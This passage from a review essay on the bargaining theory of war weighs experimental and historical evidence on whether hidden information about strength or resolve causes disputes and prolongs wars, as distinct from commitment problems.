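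In those rounds, B should fight if it would get more from war than from accepting A's demand. The next table shows what A could expect from each demand if B's cost really was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 4.

| A's demand | Costs at which B would fight | Chance of war | A's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 20% | 5.4 |
| 7 | 0 or 1 | 40% | 5.4 |
| 8 | 0, 1 or 2 | 60% | 5.0 |

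A's best demands are 6 and 7, which carry a real risk of war at these odds. But Quek gave every player a cost of 2, so that differences in cost would not affect the comparison. A player with that cost should accept a demand of 6, which leaves them 4 points, and gains nothing by fighting over a demand of 7. Players were uncertain whether their opponent had a low cost, but none did. The theory would have predicted war in 20 to 40 percent of these rounds if the computer had drawn the costs at random, but with every cost at 2 it predicted little or no war, with or without private information.

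Knowing the opponent's cost may even have caused some wars. A player who knows that B's cost is 2 has a reason to demand exactly 7, which B loses nothing by refusing. In the first three rounds played under a fixed demand, most failures to agree involved such demands.

The estimate is also imprecise. The rates of 17 and 23 percent come from 173 pairings. A rough calculation, ignoring that each student played many times, puts the difference between 6 percentage points less war and 18 points more. Bas and Schub found that secret allies raised the risk of a dispute by about 60 percent. An effect of that size here would have raised the rate of war from 17 to 27 percent, a 10-point increase that is well inside the range.

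The hidden information in Quek's game was also about the cost of war, not military strength. Fey and Ramsay's study of negotiating procedures suggests that hidden costs are easier to deal with than hidden strength. Quek limits the conclusion to private information about moderate costs of war when power is shifting. Quek also notes in the same thesis that bargaining in economics experiments generally breaks down more often when one side knows something the other does not, although the results often support the models' precise predictions only weakly.

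### When players can lie about their strength

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) did hide strength, as each player knew only whether they themselves were strong or weak. The 144 participants were paired to divide 100 points. If a pair failed to agree, the prize shrank to 70 points. A strong player then took all 70 from a weak one, while two players of equal strength got 35 each.

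Every pair of players could agree on a division that left neither worse off than fighting. Two players of equal strength could share equally, and a strong player could take 70 and leave a weak one 30. Players could first send a message about their strength, either directly to the opponent or in confidence to a mediator. The mediator was another participant in some rounds and a computer in others. The computer followed a published plan that in theory gave the best chance of peace. The first figure in each cell below comes from sessions in which half the players were strong, and the second from sessions in which a third were.

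| Message goes to | Weak players who admit weakness | Rounds that end in peace |
|---|---|---|
| the opponent | 31%, 30% | 57%, 49% |
| a human mediator | 38%, 49% | 50%, 40% |
| the computer | 57%, 64% | 55%, 46% |

When players wrote directly to their opponents, more than half of the weak ones claimed to be strong, much as one would expect from Fearon's argument about the incentive to misrepresent. But enough of them told the truth to make the messages somewhat informative. Where half of the players were strong, an opponent who claimed to be strong was telling the truth roughly 60 percent of the time.

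Weak players were much more honest with the computer, yet peace was no more common. In theory, the computer's plan should have produced peace in 87.5 percent of rounds when half of the players were strong. The computer sometimes recommended an equal split without revealing the opponent's type. A strong player should accept this split with another strong player but refuse it with a weak one, because fighting a weak player would yield 70. The plan made accepting just worthwhile for strong players, and only if everyone told the truth. Some players lied, and strong players who had told the truth rejected more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

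Casella and colleagues did not include rounds in which both players knew each other's strength, so their experiment cannot show how much of the fighting came from hidden strength. When players negotiated directly, both named their demands at the same time, so even two players who knew each other's strength could have failed to agree if each had asked for 70.

Strength is also hidden in two newer experiments. In Baranski and Cox (2025), *Bargaining and Conflict with Private Information and Communication*, each player draws a secret number between 0 and 100, and the pair bargain over 120 tokens. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the player with the higher number wins 100 tokens while the other gets nothing. A player who accepts an equal split of 60 probably has a low number, so an opponent with a middling number may do better by fighting. If only players with numbers below 50 accept, for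 example, a player with 40 would beat four out of five of them and would win 80 tokens on average by fighting, more than the 60 from splitting. That player should refuse the split, which leaves only weaker players accepting it, and the same reasoning then applies to them. Baranski and Cox therefore expect players to agree only on splits that give one of them at least 100 tokens.

*Communication in Bargaining under the Shadow of Conflict* (Huang 2026) hides only one player's strength and varies how likely that player is to be strong. Its model predicts that weak players will bluff in some conditions and that strong players will pretend to be weak in others. Pretending to be weak is closer to Japan's concealment of its strength in 1904. Baranski and Cox planned for 152 to 184 participants and Huang for 240, but neither registration lists results. Both designs compare play with and without messages,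 and neither includes a condition in which strength is public. None of these designs includes the most direct laboratory test of the theory, which would randomly assign pairs to know or not know each other's strength.

### From students to governments

Lindsey doubts that games played for small sums can capture decisions that risk thousands or millions of lives. Quek replies that the models depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size, and that higher stakes might make people more sensitive to a commitment problem. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles how a cabinet would behave. A cabinet also decides as a group. Baranski and Cox include rounds between teams of two, but they don't predict whether teams will behave differently from individuals. They mainly want to learn from the teammates' messages how players reach their decisions.

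Lindsey's other objections are harder to answer with more money or different participants. An experimenter tells players the odds, whereas a government has to estimate them from incomplete reports and can choose how much to find out or reveal. Small changes in the rules of a bargaining game can also change what the theory predicts. Experiments can therefore show that people bluff, or that they fight when they expect a promise to be broken, under rules the researcher has chosen, but historical evidence is needed to find out how often governments bargain under similar rules.

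Quek took this step for the commitment problem by studying the records of Japan's top-level meetings in 1941. The United States imposed an oil embargo that summer, which meant Japan's relative power would soon fall, and Japanese leaders then moved quickly toward war. Quek did not attempt a similar study of private information, because every historical crisis involves some and the surviving records are too incomplete to measure how much.

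## Do disputes become rarer when states know more about each other?

If hidden information causes conflict, disputes should become more common after a coup in an allied country, which makes that ally's intentions harder to judge, and rarer after the launch of a new spy satellite, which makes foreign armies easier to count. Researchers have looked for such changes in the historical record. This approach doesn't require measuring what every government knew in every crisis.

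States can be uncertain about each other's capabilities (what a state could do in a war) or resolve (how much it would sacrifice to get its way). Bargaining models usually represent a more determined state as one with lower costs of war. Fey and Ramsay showed that hidden costs and hidden strength can have different effects, so a study of resolve is only indirect evidence about secret weapons or secret allies.

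### When an opponent's ally changes government

DiLorenzo and Rooney (2018), in *Domestic Uncertainty, Third-Party Resolve, and International Conflict*, studied what happens to a rivalry when a new ruling coalition takes power in a state allied with one of the rivals. New coalitions often change foreign policy, and outsiders may not know at first how. In data on militarized disputes from 1920 to 2001, conflict became more likely after such changes, but only when the ally had no alliance with the other rival. The effect was strongest and most consistent when the ally was not a democracy.

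The earlier example of A and B, with a prize of 100 and costs of 10 each, shows how this could work. Suppose B would win with probability 0.6 if its ally C fought and 0.3 if C stayed out. As long as A is sure that C will fight, it offers 50 and B accepts. After a coup in C, A thinks C is as likely to stay out as to fight, so it offers only 20. If C's new rulers have privately promised B their help, B refuses and goes to war. A's doubt about C causes this war, because if the coup had made it obvious that C would stay out, B would have accepted the same offer of 20 and only the terms of the peace would have changed.

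This example depends on B knowing more about C's plans than A does. If both thought C equally likely to fight or stay out, both would put B's chance of winning at 0.45. War would be worth 35 to B, so A could offer B 35 and keep 65. Bas and Schub associate this kind of shared uncertainty with fewer disputes. Their finding is compatible with DiLorenzo and Rooney's if allies can ask each other what they intend but rivals cannot. That would also explain why the risk does not rise when both rivals are allied with C, since both can then ask C about its plans.

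The shared-ally cases also help test other explanations. A depression or a war scare might bring down governments and cause disputes at the same time, but it should do so whether C is allied with one rival or both. The test is imperfect because a shared ally also has a reason to restrain both sides, as the United States did with Greece and Turkey.

The most plausible alternative is that a change of regime actually weakens the ally for a while. Iran's revolutionary government, for example, purged the Shah's officers after 1979, and Iraq invaded the next year. If C's army is in disorder, A may attack B before C recovers, even if everyone knows exactly how weak C is. This would be a commitment problem, because B could not promise to keep accepting poor terms once C was strong again. Such upheavals are more common in dictatorships, so the stronger effect for non-democratic allies fits both explanations.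 Studying new governments that quickly and publicly reaffirmed their treaties could help separate the two. The risk should fall soon after the announcement if the problem is doubt about the ally's intentions, but not if it is a disorganized army.

### New leaders

Opponents also know less about a leader who has just taken office. *Leaders, Uncertainty, and Tenure*, a lesson from the course site Game Theory 101, explains that rivals have had less time to gather intelligence on a new leader. Time in office can therefore serve as a rough measure of how well rivals know a leader.

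*Militarized Disputes, Uncertainty, and Leader Tenure* (Smith and Spaniel 2019) studies how long disputes last. In its model, a state makes a series of offers to an opponent whose resolve it does not know, and the length and intensity of war shrink toward zero as the state becomes nearly certain of that resolve. Disputes involving new leaders are an estimated 25.3 percent more likely to last one month than disputes involving more experienced ones. For example, if 40 out of 100 disputes with experienced leaders lasted one month, about 50 out of 100 with new leaders would.

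This is weak evidence about whether new leaders get into more disputes. They could have more disputes but shorter ones on average if, for example, rivals tested them with many small provocations that ended within days.

Time in office also changes a leader's position at home. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) models leaders who depend on a group of supporters to stay in power. The longer a leader lasts, the more the supporters expect to gain from staying loyal, especially where the leader needs only a small group. In the model, democratic leaders generally avoid disputes, but one who is likely to lose office may gamble on a dispute to stay in office. A link between tenure and conflict could therefore arise even if foreign governments knew everything about each new leader.

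Leaders who return to office could help distinguish between the two accounts. When Winston Churchill became British prime minister again in 1951, foreign governments had already watched him run a war for five years. If rivals' knowledge of a leader is the important factor, disputes involving returning leaders should resemble those involving experienced leaders.

### Reconnaissance satellites

Early and Gartzke (2021) combined data on which countries operated reconnaissance satellites with the record of militarized disputes from 1950 to 2010. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they report that countries with these satellites were significantly less likely to be attacked in major disputes. The result holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

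Early and Gartzke attribute this to the fact that satellites work in the open. A spy who discovers a weakness has to hide the discovery, or the victim will fix it. That makes the information more useful for an attack than for bargaining. A satellite keeps working when everyone knows it is overhead. A government massing troops knows its target can see them, so it loses the benefit of surprise. Early and Gartzke accept that satellites help attackers too, but expect an advantage that everybody can see to produce concessions more often than war.

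The main alternative explanation is nuclear weapons. For most of these six decades, the only states operating reconnaissance satellites were the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and all three had nuclear weapons first. Controlling for power with CINC scores would not account for nuclear weapons, because the scores leave them out. France and Israel would make a better comparison, since both had nuclear weapons for decades before they launched reconnaissance satellites in the 1990s. If they came under attack less often after the launches, nuclear weapons would be a less likely explanation.

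Even if the satellites themselves made disputes rarer, they may have done so without correcting anyone's estimate of the balance of power. Suppose two equal states dispute a prize worth 100, war costs each of them 10, and whichever attacks first wins with probability 0.65. Each expects 55 from striking first, so no division of the prize satisfies both. Both states know the odds, but neither can credibly promise not to attack first, which Fearon classes as a commitment problem. If satellites reduce the first attacker's chance to 0.55, each expects 45 from striking first and would accept an equal split. Satellites would then prevent wars by making surprise less valuable, so their effect would not be evidence that private information causes war.

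Some historical evidence supports the idea that satellites corrected mistaken beliefs. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that American and Soviet satellites provided unprecedented amounts of information and ended the lack of intelligence of the early Cold War. In 1960 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, partly thanks to satellite photographs, US intelligence estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers, and US officials then said publicly that the United States was far ahead. Correcting the false belief did not immediately make the rivalry safer. Some historians think the exposure of Soviet weakness was one reason the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962.

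In early 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could no longer surprise its neighbor. They thought President Vladimir Putin might hesitate because of the size of the force he would need without surprise. Russia invaded anyway, but Gartzke and Early still argued afterwards that satellites make aggression less useful, since Ukrainian soldiers could know where Russia was preparing to strike. One invasion cannot refute a statistical tendency, but this one fits their own earlier caveat that satellites show what a state is doing but not why. Russia could also count Ukraine's tanks from space without learning how hard Ukrainians would fight.

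Satellite ownership is also an imprecise measure of access to satellite images. Ukraine, for example, relied on commercial images and on information from foreign governments. Early and Gartzke's limited test suggests that commercial imagery, widely available since about 2000, also reduces the risk of attack. If so, many countries without satellites had some of the same protection, and comparing them with satellite owners understates how much imagery reduces that risk.

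### Allies who know each other's armies

Military allies often plan and train together, so each learns a good deal about the other's forces. Bearce, Flanagan and Floros (2006), in *Alliances, Internal Information, and Military Conflict Among Member-States*, argue that this knowledge reduces conflict between them. They expect the information to matter most when two allies are about equally strong, because states are then least sure who would win a war.

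One objection is that states choose allies they do not expect to fight. In Russett and Oneal's analysis, the odds of a dispute were about 45 percent lower for allies than for otherwise similar pairs. This figure combines any effects of friendship, common enemies and shared information, and shared information could account for all of it or almost none.

The prediction about equal allies helps a little, since friendship alone would not obviously matter more between equals. But a common enemy might, because two great powers that need each other against a third have a lot to lose by fighting, whereas a great power can quarrel with a small ally at less risk. A more direct test would use ATOP's records of how much peacetime contact each alliance requires between the two armies. If sharing information prevents disputes, allies with joint planning should have fewer of them than allies whose treaties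 contain only a promise to help.

| Study | What changed | Cases | Result | Information about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLorenzo and Rooney | New coalition governs one rival's ally | Rivalries, 1920–2001 | Disputes more likely, except when the rivals share the ally | Mainly resolve (the ally's) |
| Smith and Spaniel | New leader takes office | Militarized disputes | 25.3% more likely to last a month | Resolve |
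| Early and Gartzke | Target operates satellites | Disputes, 1950–2010 | Major attacks less likely | Capabilities |
| Bearce and colleagues | States share information as allies | Pairs of allied states | Less conflict, mainly near parity | Capabilities |

All four results are in the direction the theory predicts. Their sizes are hard to compare with the 60 percent rise in disputes that Bas and Schub attribute to secret allies, because Smith and Spaniel's percentage is for how long disputes last. The agreement between the studies is also limited evidence for the theory, because each event changed something besides information and journals are more likely to publish results that support a hypothesis than results that show no effect.

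### What makes an army hard to assess?

Lindsey's dissertation uses formal models to show that, under broad conditions, states will often fail to gather information about their opponents or to disclose information about themselves. He concludes that uncertainty remains linked to war even when states are able to gather information.

A better test would therefore measure how uncertain states are about a particular army. Kaplow and Gartzke try to do this with public estimates of national military capabilities. The idea is that published figures partly show how hard a military is to assess. If one reference work lists 900 tanks for a country and another lists 1,500, for example, at least one is badly wrong, and a foreign government probably has trouble counting them too.

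Estimates can agree and still be wrong, because analysts often copy from one another or rely on the same source. Before 2022, published figures gave a reasonable idea of how many tanks Russia had, but many experts still expected it to take Kyiv within days. Public estimates also leave out what intelligence agencies know. Reference books may have little reliable information about a country even when its main rival has an informant on its general staff.

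Kaplow and Gartzke explain uncertainty itself, so their study does not show whether uncertainty leads to disputes. But their measures could replace much cruder measures of uncertainty, such as power parity. If disputes were more common between states whose armies are hard to assess, even among pairs with a similar balance of power, this would support Reed's argument better than parity can.

### When more certainty makes war more likely

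A government can feel certain without knowing more. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, statements that national security officials rated as 90 percent likely to be true were true only 58 percent of the time. The officials answered quickly and intuitively, so their judgments in real decisions may be better. Still, 96 percent of them would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment. Schub calls this kind of error overprecision.

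In the bargaining model, overprecision can lead an otherwise cautious government to make a demand that risks war. In the earlier case, A's chance of winning could be anything from 0.40 to 0.60. If A recognizes this, it demands 50 and there is no war. If A is instead sure that its chance is exactly 0.50, it demands 60. B refuses whenever A's true chance is below 0.50, so the risk of war rises from zero to one in two.

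Overprecision can also lower the risk of war. If A's chance could be anything from 0.20 to 0.80, a government that knew this would demand 70 and run a 67 percent risk of war. A government that felt sure of 0.50 would again demand 60, and the risk would be only 50 percent. In this example, false certainty raises the risk of war when the true range is narrower than 0.30 to 0.70 and lowers it when the range is wider. It raises the risk most when a government that knew the true range would have been cautious.

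In *Informing the Leader*, Schub (2022) measured how much uncertainty American officials expressed in private during 61 crises between 1953 and 1981. The study uses 5,404 statements by 176 people, taken from memos to presidents and records of meetings that presidents attended. Its measure is the percentage of words that appear on a list of 96 expressing uncertainty, such as "approximately", "possibility" and "unpredictable". The average was 5.2 percent. State Department officials scored 5.6 percent and officials from other agencies 5.0 percent, so the diplomats' score was about 12 percent higher, with a margin of error of 11 points.

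Much of this difference came from what each group discussed. Diplomats talked more about an opponent's politics, including its domestic unity and resolve, and officials of every kind were less certain about politics than about military matters. Diplomats discussing politics used 38 percent more words of uncertainty than defense officials discussing military matters (plus or minus 27 points). Before the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defense officials were sure that two divisions or fewer could stabilize the island, while a senior State Department official warned that the loyalties of the troops outside the capital were still uncertain. If resolve is generally harder to assess than strength, satellites can reduce a government's uncertainty only about the easier of the two.

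A diplomatic way of speaking, which a word count could mistake for doubt, probably explains little of the State Department's extra uncertainty, because the difference was very small when the topic was purely military. The diplomats were not simply more opposed to war, either. Civilian officials at the Defense Department recommended more aggressive action than the State Department in 30 percent of crises and less aggressive action in 25 percent, with no clear difference in the rest.

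*Are You Certain?*, Schub's study of 44 crises, tested how certainty was related to the outbreak of conflict. Greater certainty was associated with peace when the State Department was heavily involved in deliberations and with conflict when it was not. A similar difference appeared between presidents with and without combat experience. Both differences are statistically significant, but 44 crises are few for a model that also controls for military capabilities, type of regime, distance, the president's party and age, and the type of enemy. Schub still listed the study as a working paper in 2025.

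The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A president who has already decided to attack may exclude diplomats from meetings, and advisers who know of the decision may leave their doubts out of their memos. The documents would then show confident advisers and no diplomats at the meetings before the war, even if false certainty did not cause it.

Schub (2016), in *Certainty and War*, examines this more closely through two failures. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, John F. Kennedy relied on the CIA, which was confident that Cubans would rise up against Fidel Castro. Before the Iraq War of 2003, George W. Bush relied on the Pentagon, which was confident that Iraq would be stable after Saddam Hussein's fall. In both cases, the officials whom the president had sidelined expressed more doubt before the fighting began, so the judgment that the CIA and the Pentagon were too certain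 does not depend on hindsight. However, both operations are famous because they went badly. A fair comparison would also need crises in which a president shut out the diplomats and events went as planned.

Neither case closely fits Fearon's explanation, in which leaders hide their strength because they have reason to. The main problem each time was that the president gave too little weight to the grounds for doubt that officials in Washington already had. This is closer to Blainey's account of self-deception. More information about Castro or Saddam would have helped only if the president had listened to it.

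### Estimating two causes of war at once

Most of the alternative explanations for these results involve a commitment problem. Alam's *Uncertainty and International Conflict* describes a project that tries to distinguish commitment problems from information problems with a statistical model. The model assumes that a separate process produces each kind of problem, but a researcher sees only whether a conflict began. Statisticians call this partial observability.

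Suppose that either problem is enough to start a dispute and that the two arise independently, with yearly probabilities p and r. The chance of a dispute is then

1 − (1 − p)(1 − r).

If p is 1.5 percent and r is 1.2 percent, the result is about 2.7 percent, the baseline rate in Bas and Schub's data. It is also about 2.7 percent if p is 0.7 percent and r is 2 percent. The number of disputes alone cannot show which pair is correct.

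To separate the information process from the commitment process, the model needs at least one variable that affects only one of them. A secret ally could plausibly affect only the information process, and a rival's rapid economic growth only the commitment process. If disputes rise with the first variable while the second stays constant, researchers can attribute the increase to hidden information. The estimates depend on assigning variables to the right process, and many variables affect both. For example, a new leader's intentions are harder to judge, and the leader is less clearly bound by a predecessor's promises.

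The two problems may also occur together. A state that is arming quickly in secret creates both, because its rival does not know how strong it is now and fears how strong it will become. Alam therefore uses copulas, functions that join two probability distributions and describe how closely they are related. Some copulas imply that the two problems coincide mostly in extreme cases, while others imply that they are related more evenly throughout. Since nobody observes the two processes separately, the data may offer little help in choosing a copula. Alam's description of the project sets out this method but does not yet give estimates of how much conflict each problem causes.

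## Does hidden information make wars and disputes last longer?

The length of wars can also help distinguish hidden information from commitment problems as a cause of war. If hidden information causes a war, the war should last longer the more the two sides misjudge each other at the start, and they should tend to settle after fighting makes the balance of strength clear. But if a war begins because one side fears what the other will do once it is stronger, the reason to fight can remain even after battles make the current balance clear.

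The earlier example of A and B can show how fighting corrects a misjudgment. A must think B is strong with a probability (q) above 0.6 before it makes an offer that a strong B would accept. Suppose A dismisses B's refusal of a low offer as a bluff and changes its mind only as battles go against it. If a strong B wins 60 percent of battles and a weak B wins 30 percent, each victory for B doubles the odds that it is strong, and each defeat cuts them by a little under half. The table shows roughly how many battles A needs before it makes an acceptable offer, if B wins at the rate expected of a strong state. In the last column, battles reveal less because a strong B wins 50 percent of them and a weak B wins 40 percent.

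| A's initial belief that B is strong (q) | Battles needed (60% against 30%) | Battles needed (50% against 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 61 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 128 |

A long war in this example requires either a large initial mistake or battles that reveal little.

### Wars between armies of equal size

In *How Initiators End Their Wars*, Slantchev (2004) tested the prediction on 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991. His earlier slides (Slantchev 2003) contain detailed estimates for the same number of wars, though the published figures may differ slightly. The wars lasted 14 months on average, but half ended within 5.6 months.

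Slantchev used military parity as a stand-in for uncertainty, which is a weak point, since equal states can know each other's armies well. The index is

1 − |M₁ − M₂| / (M₁ + M₂),

where M₁ and M₂ are the numbers of military personnel on the two sides. It equals 1 when the armies are the same size and 0.4 when one is four times as large as the other.

The statistical model multiplies a war's expected length by a factor for each of its characteristics. Military parity has a coefficient of 1.17, with a standard error of 0.54. Moving from a four-to-one advantage to equality raises the parity index by 0.6, which multiplies the expected length by e^(0.6 × 1.17), or about 2. If half of the wars fought at a four-to-one advantage ended within 5.6 months, the model implies that about 27 percent of them would last more than a year, compared with about 48 percent of wars between equal opponents. The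 95 percent interval for the doubling is wide, from 7 percent longer to nearly four times as long.

Slantchev expected uncertainty about resources to lengthen wars too. But the coefficient for reserve parity, which compares the two sides' populations, is −0.68 with a standard error of 0.53, which points to shorter wars but is not statistically significant. States with armies of similar size often have similar populations, so the estimates for soldiers and population partly offset each other. By these estimates, going from a four-to-one ratio to equality in both would lengthen a war by only about a third.

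A simpler explanation for the effect of military parity is that a large army can quickly overrun a small one. Wars between equals would then last longer even if both governments knew the exact balance of forces. Terrain has the most clearly significant effect in the model, which suggests that the physical difficulty of winning matters a great deal, whatever each side believes.

The model's predictions are off by a median of 3.8 months. An earlier model with 17 variables was off by 5.1 months, but 3.8 is still a large error when the median war lasts 5.6 months. The model's largest error was predicting that a war of about eight years would end in less than ten months. The sizes of the armies and the other prewar conditions in the model do not capture what kept that war going.

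Slantchev also found that states that start wars do worse when prewar conditions predict a longer war. If an initiator has a 60 percent chance of gaining something, adding a year to the predicted length lowers that chance to about 41 percent. In the learning account, the initiator gradually discovers that its opponent is tougher than expected and settles for less. But the predicted length depends partly on terrain, and attacking over difficult ground could lengthen a war and worsen the initiator's result even if neither side learned anything.

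The link between parity and war length may also have weakened. Irajpanah points out that wars between unequal sides have grown longer over time, while wars between equal sides have not. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, for example, the United States fought for years against much weaker opponents. Slantchev's data do not include the war in Afghanistan.

### What do battles reveal?

*Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay 2008) studies the fighting within wars, using US Army data on 379 battles between 35 pairs of warring states, in wars from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. For each battle, Ramsay recorded whether it was the last between the two sides and how many days of battle they had already fought.

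Ramsay's test separates two kinds of hidden information. If states start out disagreeing about who would win a long war, each day of battle should bring their estimates closer, and the chance that the war ends should keep rising. If they are unsure of each other's resolve, some will have bluffed their way into a war they did not want and should quit early. Only the determined states would then remain, so the chance that the war ends should rise at first and then fall.

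The data look more like the second pattern. The chance that a war ends rises over the first 30 to 40 days of battle and then falls, and after 250 to 300 days it is lower than at the first battle. It rises steeply again only in the longest wars, which Ramsay attributes to exhaustion. Hidden information could therefore explain many short wars, but Ramsay doubts that disagreement about who would win keeps the long ones going.

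A falling chance of peace is weaker evidence against learning than it seems. Suppose that half of all wars have a 30 percent chance of ending after any given battle, the other half have a 5 percent chance, and nobody learns anything from fighting. The average chance is 17.5 percent at first, about 9 percent after five battles and 6 percent after ten, because most of the wars that are easy to end have dropped out. Differences in bluffing could produce this decline, but so could differences in terrain or in what the two sides want. The average could fall even if learning raised the chance of peace within each war, as long as the easiest wars to settle left the data fast enough. When Ramsay allowed for lasting differences between wars and decades, the curve kept its shape but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.114).

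Ramsay's results also conflict with Slantchev's on parity. In Ramsay's data, a war was especially likely to end after a given battle when the two states had equal CINC scores, perhaps because neither could hope to win outright. This pattern disappeared once Ramsay allowed for differences between wars and decades. The two studies measure strength differently, and Ramsay's sample consists mostly of wars involving Western powers or Israel, so neither result settles how parity affects the length of wars.

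*Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger 2016) covers far more wars, using monthly battle deaths for each participant in every interstate war on the Correlates of War list. Monthly figures can separate accumulated losses, spikes in intensity and changes in battlefield results, which a total for the whole war combines. If an army loses 2,000 men a month for five months and then 10,000 in the sixth, its accumulated losses are 20,000 and the sixth month is a spike in intensity. Whether its results have worsened depends on how many men the enemy lost over the same period.

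Weisiger concludes that settlement becomes more likely as fighting accumulates, but not after short spikes in intensity, and that a state is more likely to make concessions when its results have worsened. This makes sense if leaders are learning from the fighting, because a long run of poor results is harder than one terrible month to attribute to bad luck or the expected losses of a planned offensive. Ramsay similarly estimates that the most lopsided surprises in battle raised the chance that a war ended from about 8 to 25 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

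Weisiger also finds that new leaders without political ties to whoever began the war are more likely to take power when it is going badly, and more likely to end it, especially in autocracies. This is only partly a story about learning. A leader who expects to lose office or worse after a defeat may fight on after the evidence is clear, and a successor can act on the same evidence without that fear. In March 1849, for example, Victor Emmanuel of Sardinia negotiated an armistice with Austria within a week of succeeding his defeated father. (A son hardly lacks ties to his father, so the case fits only half of Weisiger's argument.)

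*Explaining War Termination* reports a seemingly different result about intensity. It compares 23 interstate wars between 1945 and 1992 and finds that massive fighting at the outset was nearly necessary for a quick ceasefire, but not sufficient. Heavy fighting in the opening days may reveal more than a spike three years later, when both sides already know a good deal. But the finding could also follow partly from how researchers define wars. The usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths would exclude short wars with little early fighting, because a war that ends in ten days must average at least 100 deaths a day to qualify, while a war that lasts a year can average fewer than three.

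### Talks during wars

If fighting reveals strength, negotiators should reach agreements soon after it does. For *Words of War*, Min (2025) collected daily data on 1,708 battles and 189 periods of negotiation in 92 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. The two sides were negotiating on only 17 percent of war days, which supports Fearon's observation that combatants spend long periods fighting without negotiating. About a quarter of the negotiations ended a war.

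Min prefers battle data to Weisiger's casualty counts, partly because casualty figures can be very unreliable. Historians' estimates for the battle of Tuyutí, in Paraguay's war against its neighbors in the 1860s, range from 7,000 to 16,000. A government may also accept heavy losses to take a position it values, so losses do not necessarily mean failure. But Min gives a skirmish over a fort the same weight as the battle of Verdun, and the two world wars account for nearly half of the entries in the data.

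The main measure is the imbalance in battles won over the past 60 days. If one side has won five and the other two, the imbalance is three, regardless of which side started the war. Before 1945, a larger imbalance made negotiations more likely to begin and more likely to end the war. After 1945, it no longer predicted when negotiations would begin, but it still predicted whether they would end the war.

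Min attributes the change to outside pressure. Talks took place on 11 percent of war days before 1945 and on 28 percent afterwards, when the United Nations and other institutions could press both sides to negotiate. Talks initiated by outsiders ended a war 14 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for talks the combatants sought themselves. Outsiders may step in mainly when the two sides are furthest from agreement, so the difference doesn't measure how well mediation works.

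These results fit the theory and count against the common idea that a painful stalemate leads enemies to negotiate. However, an imbalance on the battlefield does more than reveal which side is stronger. The losing side may already have lost the disputed territory, or be about to, and would then settle even if it had known from the start that it was weaker. Min also notes earlier research suggesting that clear battlefield trends help the two sides reach agreements that neither has a reason to break, which would help with a commitment problem as well as with hidden information.

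Governments can also use talks to hide their intentions. In Min's account, an offer to negotiate may look like weakness and encourage the enemy to fight harder, so governments avoid making one even when a deal is available. Others negotiate to gain time. Ukraine refused a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire in October 2022 because it suspected that Russia wanted to rest and resupply its forces, and Russian sources later confirmed the suspicion. The incentive to misrepresent intentions can therefore prolong a war well after the first battles, but this effect cannot be detected by counting battles.

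### Disputes and interventions

Evidence from conflicts short of war is thinner. Smith and Spaniel's finding that disputes last longer under new leaders fits the prediction, but new leaders also differ from experienced ones in other ways. Metzger (2013), in *Conflict Dynamics in Militarized Interstate Disputes*, suggests that learning may work differently depending on what is at stake. In her study, considerations about the future most influenced decisions about less important issues, while history most influenced decisions about very important ones. In bargaining models, leaders look ahead and revise their forecasts as evidence comes in. If Metzger is right, these models describe a minor quarrel over fishing rights better than a fight over a historic province, even though the fight over the province is more likely to become a war.

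*At What Price Victory* (Sullivan 2008) studies how long military operations last when a state is unsure what victory will require. Such a state risks choosing a long, expensive and unsuccessful campaign. Its uncertainty need not come from information the other side is hiding, since the other side may know no better. Some long wars that appear to result from hidden strength may therefore result from ignorance on both sides.

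### The objection from long wars

Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, uses the contrast between two of Austria's wars to argue that wars have several causes, and that hidden information explains short wars better than long ones. In the summer of 1866, Austria and Prussia fought over which of them would dominate Germany. A single battle, at Königgrätz on July 3, decided the war, which lasted less than two months. The war Austria entered in 1914 lasted more than four years.

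The following table gives his breakdown of interstate wars over the past two centuries. A long war is one that lasts more than a year, and intensity is the rate at which deaths accumulate.

| Type of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, low intensity | 43% | 2% | Falklands, Kosovo |
| Short, high intensity | 29% | 3% | Russo-Finnish War, Persian Gulf War |
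| Long, low intensity | 18% | 9% | Franco-Turkish War, Vietnam |
| Long, high intensity | 10% | 86% | World wars, Iran–Iraq War |

If two governments disagree about their relative strength, intense fighting should soon show that at least one of them is wrong. Weisiger therefore expects a war over such a disagreement to be long or intense, but not both. A war caused by a commitment problem can be both. A declining state that attacks to stop its rival's rise needs a victory large enough to stop it, and has reason to keep fighting until then, even if it understands the two sides' relative strength well.

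Weisiger adds a mechanism that can make these wars worse. The declining state says it is acting in self-defense against a rival that would otherwise attack. A rival that had no such plans concludes that this excuse is a lie and that its attacker is aggressive by nature. It therefore trusts no promise from the attacker, refuses to negotiate and demands unconditional surrender. Hidden information is involved here too, since only the rival knows that its intentions were peaceful, but years of fighting do not reveal those intentions to the attacker.

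The breakdown of deaths does not identify the cause of any war. The worst 10 percent is perhaps ten wars, and a historian who knows that a war lasted eight years may find it easier to see a commitment problem in its origins. Still, the argument explains why battles that produced much information failed to end the First World War, and it is consistent with Ramsay's finding that long wars become harder to end.

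### Can a war create new secrets?

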